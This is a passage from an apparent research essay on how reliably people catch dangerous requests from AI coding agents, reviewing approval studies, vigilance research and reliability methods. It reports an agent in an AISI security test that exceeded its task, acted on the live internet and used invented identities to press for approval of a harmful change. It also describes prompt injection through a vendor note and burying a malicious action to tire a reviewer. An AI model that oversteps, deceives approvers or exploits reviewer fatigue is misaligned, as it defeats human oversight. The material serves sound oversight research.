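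The origins of the numbers are another reason for caution. Boring and Blackman wrote in 2007 that SPAR-H's source documents did not properly explain where its multipliers came from, and traced most of them back to THERP. Similar answers from the two methods are therefore weak evidence that either is right. IDHEAS-ECA has a better-documented basis, since the NRC has published the human error data behind it and plans to add more. But the way it combines the effects of several conditions was uncertain enough that the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations.

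The most direct way to check an HRA method is to predict how often people will fail at a task and then watch them do it. In the International HRA Empirical Study, the NRC and research institutes from several countries compared predictions from a set of HRA methods with the performance of control-room crews in a simulator. Such a study can show whether a method identifies the harder tasks and the reasons crews struggle with them, but it can do little to confirm a low failure probability. If 20 crews attempt a task and none fails, the true failure probability could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, so the result would be consistent with a prediction of either 1% or 0.1%.

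Tests of approvers can be much larger than tests of reactor operators, because answering a prompt takes seconds and a simulated reactor accident takes hours. The 86.4% miss rate of Anthropic's paid testers suggests that assuming SPAR-H's ordinary conditions can be far too optimistic for this work. To get that figure from a base value of 1%, the multipliers would need a product of about 630, roughly three times that of the hurried programmer. An analyst who had seen the result could probably find enough bad conditions to reach 630, but probably few would have done so beforehand.

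### When the system being supervised is an AI

*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes three difficulties with applying the traditional methods to such systems.

The first difficulty is fitting the AI system into the calculation. HRA methods use fixed lists of task types and conditions, and none of these methods was designed with AI in mind. It is also hard to predict how a system with billions of parameters will behave, so it may cause kinds of human error that nobody has listed. If the system keeps learning, the analysis soon goes out of date. An analysis of a coding agent can go out of date even if the agent doesn't learn during use, because the company behind it can replace the model, and a miss rate estimated for the old model's requests may not hold for the new one's.

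Skogstad and colleagues suggest some partial solutions. An analyst could include the AI system under the human-machine interface, which in SPAR-H already covers the adequacy of software, or under task complexity or training. If people came to regard the system as more like a person, it could go under teamwork, though in 2024 they thought this seemed like science fiction. Teamwork now looks like a reasonable choice for agents that explain and argue for their plans. The agent's proposal had sounded sensible to Grigorev, and a better screen layout might not have made him doubt it. But all of these choices still rely on multipliers that were set for other systems, and Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and conditions made for AI.

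The second difficulty is that AI changes the human's job. As a system improves, the people supervising it may come to rely on it, lose skill and stop paying attention, until they are only nominally in the decision loop. Skogstad and colleagues point out that this gradual change is hard to capture in one number, and that analysts can easily be too optimistic about someone who rarely has to act but must suddenly take control. Claude Code's automatic mode closely fits the arrangement they call "human in the loop for exceptions". SPAR-H would give the person in that role the same base value on the first day and after six uneventful months, unless the analyst remembered to change a label.

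The third difficulty is that introducing AI can affect people's work indirectly. It can change how many people an organisation employs, what training they need and how much status their job has, and any of these may affect how well they work. For instance, a company might install an approval gate and then cut the number of experienced engineers who could recognise a dangerous request. An analysis of the prompt alone would not include the effect of that cut.

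More recent work only partly addresses this. Xiao and colleagues review ways of using AI to support the analysis, such as estimating an operator's mental state in real time. Estimating how well a person supervises an AI system is a different problem. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, by Jafarli and Al-Douri, comes closer. It applies Phoenix, a newer HRA method, to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which the pilots struggled with software that kept pushing the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Phoenix links the conditions, the mental processes they disturb and the resulting errors in a network of probabilities. In one case, high stress and reduced attention raised the probability of a wrong movement from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

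They estimated the highest chance of error for trimming the stabiliser by hand, which the crew failed to do, and low chances for two steps that the crew completed. This is encouraging, but they already knew what had happened when they chose the conditions. Skogstad and colleagues likewise consider analyses after the event much more straightforward, because the behaviour of every system is already known. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the failure modes of AI systems to future work.

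### No checklist for a new request

The crash analysis also depended on a written procedure. Jafarli and Al-Douri used the pilots' checklist for a runaway stabiliser to derive five tasks, each of which the crew could complete or fail. Much of THERP works similarly, with the analyst estimating how often people will leave out a step in a written procedure or do it wrongly. Approvers seldom have a procedure for deciding whether a particular command is right in a particular folder on a particular day. An analyst using SPAR-H could treat the missing procedure as a serious defect or as normal for the job, and the two choices would give very different estimates.

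Control-room emergencies also tend to set off alarms and produce abnormal readings, so the crew knows that something needs diagnosing. A dangerous request appears in the same box as a request to run the tests, so the approver first has to notice that something needs diagnosing. A base value taken from people who already know that will be too low.

The largest difference is in what the approver can know. Multipliers describe conditions that make people more likely to misjudge the information they have, so they cannot represent a missing fact like the one that misled Grigorev. SPAR-H gives a 9.2% chance of error for a poor display and otherwise ordinary conditions, but almost anyone who believed what he believed would have agreed. IDHEAS-ECA is better suited to such cases because its base probability depends partly on whether the necessary information is available.

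It is therefore better to sort dangerous requests by what the prompt reveals before estimating a miss rate. Suppose the prompt contains enough information to recognise 90 of the company's 100 dangerous requests, and approvers miss 1% of those. The other 10 can't be recognised from the prompt, so approvers miss them all. The average miss rate is then 10.9%. Better training, more time and less stress might halve the misses among the 90, but the average would fall only to about 10.5%. If the prompt showed the missing facts and the other 10 became as easy to recognise as the 90, the average would fall to 1%.

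## How often do people approve dangerous AI requests when tested?

SPAR-H would predict that an approver misses about 1% of dangerous requests under ordinary conditions. In tests published in 2026, people missed between 24% and 86% on average. Much of that spread probably comes from how each test was set up, especially whether people knew they were supposed to look for danger.

### One dangerous prompt per session

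Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

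Of the 1,053 testers, 910 (86.4%) approved the dangerous command and 143 refused it. With this many testers, chance would move the approval rate by only about two percentage points either way. The rate rose from about 83% early in a session to about 95% after 50 or more prompts, perhaps because approving had become a habit. The automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands and allowed only 6 of the 143 that testers had refused.

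Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe prompts, so it is hard to say how well they distinguished safe prompts from dangerous ones. Real Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused safe prompts about as often, then early in a session they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. After 50 prompts, they would barely have distinguished the two, refusing 5% of dangerous commands and an assumed 3% of safe ones.

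A paid tester also has less reason to be careful than a programmer with a live database. Wiping a disposable test environment hurts nobody, so some testers may have understood the command and approved it anyway to get on with the session. The 86.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often people would approve obviously dangerous commands on systems they care about. But many real dangerous requests are harder to recognise. `terraform destroy` fitted what Grigorev thought he was doing, whereas a clearly dangerous command in a coding exercise should stand out to anyone who reads it.

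Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment in the announcement that the classifier would replace human approval as the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. The developer Simon Willison wrote the next day that he accepted the classifier as better than constant approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of separate results on attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The test of human approvers needs independent confirmation just as much.

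Even taken at face value, the experiment compares the classifier only with an average tester. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. It conceded that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The experiment can't show how many people review actions that carefully, or how long they keep doing so.

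### What real sessions add

Real users approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans, but neither figure measures how often they approve dangerous requests. The approval rate seems to have risen during the year, from 93% in the earlier Anthropic post.

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any command that starts with `python`, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. Users aren't asked to approve the commands these rules cover, so reviewing prompts carefully can't stop a dangerous one.

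Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

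Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 6 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 6 in each mode. If they flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 classifier sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The actual flagging rates may have been much closer together, but the announcement doesn't include them.

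Advance rules also complicate the comparison, because some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked about. But the classifier lets agents work for longer without stopping, which gives each session more chances to go wrong, so its advantage per action could be larger than the figures suggest. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

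### A game about spotting threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports a lower miss rate in a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and the game freezes for a few seconds after a mistake. The game logged more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. On average, players missed about one threat in three, but the rate varied widely by type of threat.

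| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting the whole file system | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Installing a package with a misspelt name | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The command itself didn't show what the script would do, but the agent's log just above the prompt in the game showed that it would send data to an outside address. Players missed the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, against 28.4% for other attacks in the same category.

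Some players avoided misses by blocking many safe commands. Although 35.2% caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command for deleting old build files, 45% of the time.

scalex.dev acknowledges that this was an informal game. Players chose to take part, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The right answer was sometimes debatable. Players split almost evenly over a command to read a shell settings file, which is harmless unless the programmer keeps passwords there.

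Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, while testers in the Anthropic experiment missed 86.4% of clearly dangerous ones. The people and the commands differed, but probably not by enough to explain a sevenfold gap. Most people who use such tools can apparently recognise a destructive command when their task is to spot it. The testers had a coding task to finish, and either didn't read the prompt closely or didn't think it mattered.

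### Showing people more of the facts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters when an approval prompt leaves out facts the approver needs. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and the request is dangerous only because of how the agent made the file.

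Eighty unpaid volunteers each answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. Those shown a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a single statement of what the action would do, and people using it approved 24.2%.

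Missing facts account for roughly four in ten of the misses under the conventional prompt, since the miss rate was 55.0% without those facts and 32.5% with them. People made the remaining misses even when they had all the information they needed. The further gain from organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced misses by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

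The median decision also took longer with the best display, at 33 seconds compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and refusals of safe requests rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. At the company with a million requests a year, a 14.2% false refusal rate would mean refusing about 142,000 safe actions to stop perhaps 76 of the 100 dangerous ones. Half of the requests in the test were unsafe, and people would presumably refuse less often if unsafe requests were rarer, but they might then also catch a smaller share of them.

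Better displays don't reliably make people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, though the browser showed two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

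### People outside programming, and faulty code

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people with no professional software background. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group approved these in 96 of 238 decisions, or 40.3%.

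Many of those actions were mild. The one approved most often, by 88.2% of the group, was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which plenty of travellers would welcome. Without it, the approval rate falls to 66 of 204, or 32.4%. But 35.3% of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages. These are closer to dangerous requests, although no real files or messages were involved.

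Another group set standing rules before the simulated day began. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Part of the difference may arise because people who had banned a type of action were never asked about it. But Yan found higher approval in this group for all seven actions, so a miss rate measured under one arrangement may not apply to another, even for the same requests.

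Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured a related failure: how often people accept faulty code. They gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. In one, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 such tasks (61%), and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

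In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. Rerunning the supplied example, for instance, would never have revealed the problem with refunds. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects, compared with 16.7% for the six beginners. An approver facing a disguised request may likewise check it, feel sure and still miss the danger, so asking approvers how confident they are is a poor way to find their mistakes.

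One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need as much effort. This supports the suspicion that some of Anthropic's testers were careless because they had nothing at risk.

Attackers can also exploit people's trust in AI assistants. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that few of their 303 participants noticed when an attacker had turned an AI assistant against them.

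### A reviewer who refused

In at least one recent case, a human maintainer of an open-source software project refused a dangerous request from an AI agent. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in July 2026 during which the agent went beyond its task and acted on the live internet. The agent proposed a harmful change to the project and used invented identities to press for approval.

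The institute noticed the incident because of unusual network traffic, before it knew about the proposal. It would therefore probably have found out even if the maintainer had said yes, so the case didn't come to light just because the maintainer refused. But a single case doesn't show that maintainers catch more of these requests than Anthropic's testers did. If they missed them just as often, about one in seven would still refuse.

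The maintainer was also in a different position from someone approving an agent's commands. Maintainers tend to be suspicious of changes proposed by strangers, and they review them as a separate task. A programmer answering a prompt chose to use the agent and is usually trying to finish something else. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

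### From one request to several

If answers are independent, at a miss rate of 86.4% the chance of refusing two dangerous requests in a row is 0.136 × 0.136, or 1.8%, so the chance of at least one miss is 98%. At a lower miss rate, it takes more dangerous requests to reach the same chance. The table applies the same formula and assumption to the other tests.

| Test | Miss rate | At least one miss in 2 dangerous requests | At least one miss in 10 |
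|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | 86.4% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 40.3% | 64% | 99% |
| scalex.dev, all threats | 33.7% | 56% | 98% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 24.2% | 43% | 94% |
| scalex.dev, obviously destructive commands | 11.7% | 22% | 71% |

Independence is a reasonable assumption if each request goes to a different, randomly chosen person, but it is less safe if one person answers them all. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether every tester had an 86.4% chance of approving it or whether 86.4% of them would approve anything. In the second case, if the same person received two dangerous requests, at least one would be approved 86.4% of the time, not 98%, and adding more requests wouldn't change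 that.

In the game, the average run contained three or four threats. If every player had caught each threat with the same 66.3% chance, about a quarter of players would have caught them all. Instead, 35.2% did, and 7% approved every prompt they saw. Differences in run length explain some of this, but players almost certainly also differed in how carefully they looked. The choice of approver therefore matters a good deal for a company that has only one.

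## Does the miss rate stay the same as requests accumulate?

Miss rates differ between approvers, and one approver's rate can also change during a day. In Anthropic's test, refusals of the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At least four things can cause a decline like that. Attention fades with time on a task. People stop reading prompts that look like ones they have already answered, so the number of prompts matters as well as the hours. They overlook things that seldom appear, so it also matters how rare dangerous requests are. And they come to trust a system that is usually right. A break may restore their attention without reducing their trust in the agent.

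### Attention over a long session

Psychologists call the loss of attention over time the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a 2025 review, traces the discovery of this effect to work that Norman Mackworth published in 1948. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour.

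The drop depends on how rare the targets are as well as on time. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021), people watched dots move along marked paths and pressed a button when a dot left its path and headed for an object in the middle of the screen. When only 6% of the relevant dots went astray, people missed 40% of them at the start and 76% after about half an hour. When half went astray, misses fell from 29% to about 17% over the same period. The rare condition had only two targets in each block of just under two minutes, so the 40% and 76% are rough, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

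Approving requests is closer to the rare condition, although an approver at least has to press a key for every prompt. It also resembles breast screening, where experts judge one case after another and very few contain cancer. Detection does not seem to decline there. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts examined mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They became faster, going from 74 to 55 seconds a case, and sent fewer women for further tests (3.2% instead of 4.7%), so their overall accuracy improved. An earlier Norwegian study found a small loss, with about 5% fewer cancers detected by the hundredth case, but it could not count the cancers that the radiologists missed.

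The screening experts set their own pace, took breaks when they liked and knew that a mistake could be fatal. Approval prompts also wait for an answer, so people may stay attentive longer when approving requests than Mackworth's observers did. But reading mammograms is the experts' whole job, while a programmer usually sees a prompt as an interruption.

### Prompts that look alike

Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated. In hospitals, it is called alert fatigue, when clinicians see so many computer warnings that they stop taking them in. Salerno and colleagues review research that found repeated exposure to browser warnings and other security dialogues can also reduce attention.

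In a study from October 2026, Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about the prompts that AI agents show. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher, since few people like to call themselves careless.

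Attention may fall more for some requests than for others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Someone who approves the fortieth test run without checking it may still stop at a deletion. If so, habituation is most dangerous when a harmful request looks routine, as `terraform destroy` did to Grigorev after an evening of similar commands.

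The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with habituation, but the test doesn't separate habituation from other possible causes. Testers who had answered 50 prompts had also spent longer working and watching the agent behave well.

### Dangers that seldom appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

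In Wolfe's later explanation, people give up searching sooner when targets are rare and want stronger evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object stays about the same. Responding this way to unlikely events is sensible in ordinary life, but not when each miss has serious consequences.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The two settings also differed in ways other than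 prevalence, but real patients should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic.

Very rare targets can be much harder to catch. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an analysis of about 200 million searches in a phone game about airport X-rays. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. This matters for gates because dangerous requests come in many kinds. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a particular kind, such as a disguised data leak, may be even rarer.

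The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none in a search for lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people often miss rare targets because they answer too fast, even though they know the target was there, and that they correct themselves if they get the chance. A gate could offer that chance by holding an approved command for a few seconds before running it. The delay would help people who quickly notice their mistake, but not those who never read the command.

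All of these tasks involve searching pictures, which is different from reading a command. The tests of approvers loosely fit the same pattern. The miss rate was highest, at 86.4%, where each session had a single dangerous prompt, and lower where a third or half of the requests were threats, but the tests also used different people and commands.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects evidence from medicine and aviation. In one experiment, trainee doctors read heart traces with the help of software that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. In another, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.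 Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference, so an agent's explanation of its own command may not protect the approver from being misled.

People can also make errors they intended to avoid. Some pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, then did so in a flight simulator.

These experiments show that people follow bad advice, but not how much more readily they follow it after a long run of good advice. Stein calls this growth in trust "learned carelessness" and explains that when errors are rare, people learn from experience that checking is seldom worth the effort. In the survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times.

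If an agent's last 9,999 requests were safe, the next one almost certainly is too, so a busy person who has to guess should guess "safe". But people review requests to catch the rare unsafe one, and a reviewer who approves because of the agent's record adds no protection against it.

### Can a safer agent make the gate less safe?

A safer agent makes fewer dangerous requests and builds up a better record, which may well raise reviewers' miss rate. The expected number of misses still falls as long as the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the number of dangerous requests shrinks.

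In Wolfe's experiment, the reduction in targets won easily. Per 1,000 pictures, people missed 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and 3 of 10 at 1% prevalence. The airport game is less reassuring. In 10,000 bags, an item that appears in 1% of them turns up 100 times, and players who miss 8% let 8 through. An item that appears in 0.15% turns up 15 times, and players who miss 73% let 11 through. So the rarer item gets past slightly more often. (The game's percentages are averages over different items, and the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise.)

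Suppose the company with 100 dangerous requests a year switches to an agent that makes only 10. Its staff used to miss 1% of dangerous requests. The table shows what happens if their miss rate stays at 1%, doubles, or rises ninefold. Miss rates roughly doubled in Wolfe's experiment when prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, and rose ninefold in the airport game.

| Dangerous requests a year | Miss rate | Expected misses | Chance of at least one miss |
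|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (old agent) | 1% | 1.0 | 63.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18.3% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 61.1% |

If the miss rate rose more than tenfold, the company would expect more misses than before. This risk is greatest for a careful team, because its miss rate has the most room to rise. No miss rate can exceed 100%, so if people already miss 86.4% of dangerous requests, cutting those requests by more than 13.6% is certain to reduce the expected number of misses. For a team that misses 1%, only a cut of more than 99% would give the same guarantee.

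The company can also cancel out the gain by giving the new agent more work because it seems safe. If the company gives it ten times as much, the staff will again face 100 dangerous requests. At a 2% miss rate, their chance of missing at least one would be 86.7%, compared with 63.4% originally.

The average miss rate can rise even if approvers stay just as careful. If 10 of the company's 100 dangerous requests can't be recognised from the prompt, approvers will miss all 10. If they also miss 1% of the other 90, the expected total is 10.9 misses. An agent that stopped making those 90 requests would reduce the expected misses only to 10, but the average miss rate would rise to 100%. As agents become safer, requests that approvers can't recognise will probably make up a larger share of the dangerous ones, since developers can most easily train away the mistakes that people notice.

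The rare-target effect also gives companies a reason to approve harmless requests automatically. Doing so makes dangerous requests more common among those that people review, so approvers who behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment should miss a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

### A rate that doubles during a shift

When each dangerous request i has its own miss rate pᵢ, the chance of at least one miss is

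1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means "multiply together for every i".

Suppose the staff miss 1% of dangerous requests in the first half of each shift and 2% in the second half, and the year's 100 dangerous requests split evenly between the halves. The chance of at least one miss that year is 1 − 0.99^50 × 0.98^50, or 78.0%. A constant rate of 1.5% would give almost the same answer. But a company that tested its staff only in the first hour of a morning, and found a miss rate of 1%, would underestimate its yearly risk as 63.4%.

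The timing of dangerous requests also affects the chance of missing at least one. If 80 of the 100 came in the second half of the shift, perhaps because people leave deployments and clean-up until the end of the day, that chance would be 83.8%.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Emre Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, models the decline explicitly in order to ask how much an agent should send to a person. An automated guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judges the request at position ℓ in the queue correctly with probability

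r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 50% at the 75th and levelling off at 20% from the 90th.

If the guard escalates everything, 39% of the dangerous actions take effect. At the best setting, it escalates 72% of actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones take effect, including those the guard allowed. With a capacity of 25, the figures are 57% and 42%. Beyond a certain point, escalating more actions therefore makes the simulated system less safe.

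No person took part in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumed decline. Applying the formula by hand with C = 50 gives an average of 44.4 mistakes over 125 reviews, or 36%, which is close to the simulated 39%. Turan also notes that it is optimistic to assume a reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers were wrong about 83% of the time while still fresh.

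The percentages also differ from ordinary miss rates, because Turan counts 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, and 52 of those only need someone's approval. A careful person might well allow those 52.

The model's logic is more useful than its numbers. If a session already runs past the 90th review, adding one request near the beginning moves every later request back one place. The fresh reviewer will judge the added request correctly, but reliability drops by 2 percentage points at each of the 40 places where it is falling, for a total loss of 80 points. Asking about the extra action therefore helps only if it is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the requests it pushes back. If the guard could not tell risky actions from safe ones at all, escalating everything would still be best. Asking less helps only by leaving out requests that are clearly safer than the rest.

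An attacker could exploit the decline by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, with a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed reliable until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, then began to fail.

### Losing the skill to judge

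Some changes take months, and rest doesn't reverse them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and is less ready for the rare moment when the machine fails.

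Mitchell and colleagues think current agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, reasoning and output faster than anyone can read, and asks for approval at moments set by its own processing. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident, simplified summaries that users check even less carefully.

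One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. That explains why the work is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it, as the breast-screening experts did over a session. A stronger reply is that approving requests may not maintain the skill needed to check them. A radiologist who checks mammograms all day practises the skill the check requires, but a programmer who approves an agent's database commands has stopped writing such commands and may slowly forget what a bad one looks like.

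Mitchell and colleagues point out that better explanations may not help, because people seldom study them closely and they can be wrong. Their evidence that people lose skill comes largely from other settings, including a few early studies of people writing essays with a language model, so the size of the effect on approvers is unknown. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Drawing on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

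### Practice and feedback

Researchers have had mixed success in countering the rare-target effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven methods, including forcing people to answer more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but it also increased false alarms.

Telling people that they are doing badly has a similar drawback. Kunar and colleagues had students search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer, and falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people miss 20%. Those students then missed fewer cancers than students who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not measurably change. In another experiment, students missed fewer cancers after reading about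 the medical importance of the task, so approvers may also do better when they know how much harm a miss could do.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues reported a more promising result in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (January 2026). They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. For about half the students, they scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which the program pointed out after the student answered. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Bunching the extra displays in the middle of the task worked about as well.

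Later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the extra targets help by making targets seem more common, not just through the feedback. When students searched for two different letters, the extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in those displays. An approver who regularly meets harmless imitations of `rm -rf /` may therefore get better at spotting crude deletions without getting better at noticing that a routine-looking script sends customer data to an outside address.

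## How is dependence between two checks modelled?

A company that cannot make one approver reliable enough may have a second person check the same requests, and run an action only if both allow it. Engineers call this redundancy. If each approver misses 1% of dangerous requests, and one missing a request makes the other no more likely to miss it, the two rates can be multiplied and the pair will miss 1 in 10,000. That is the miss rate the company in the running example needs to keep its yearly risk to 1%. Under that condition, adding a second approver is as good as making the first one a hundred times more reliable.

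The correct calculation is

joint miss rate = p × q

where p is the first approver's miss rate and q is the conditional miss rate, the chance that the second approver misses a dangerous request given that the first missed it. Multiplying 1% by 1% assumes that q is just the second approver's ordinary miss rate. But the requests that get past the first approver are not a random sample. They are probably more confusing than most, and the second approver may know that a colleague has already said yes. Swain and Guttmann consider the same sum for one plant worker checking another, and call independence in that situation "most unusual".

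### Five levels of dependence

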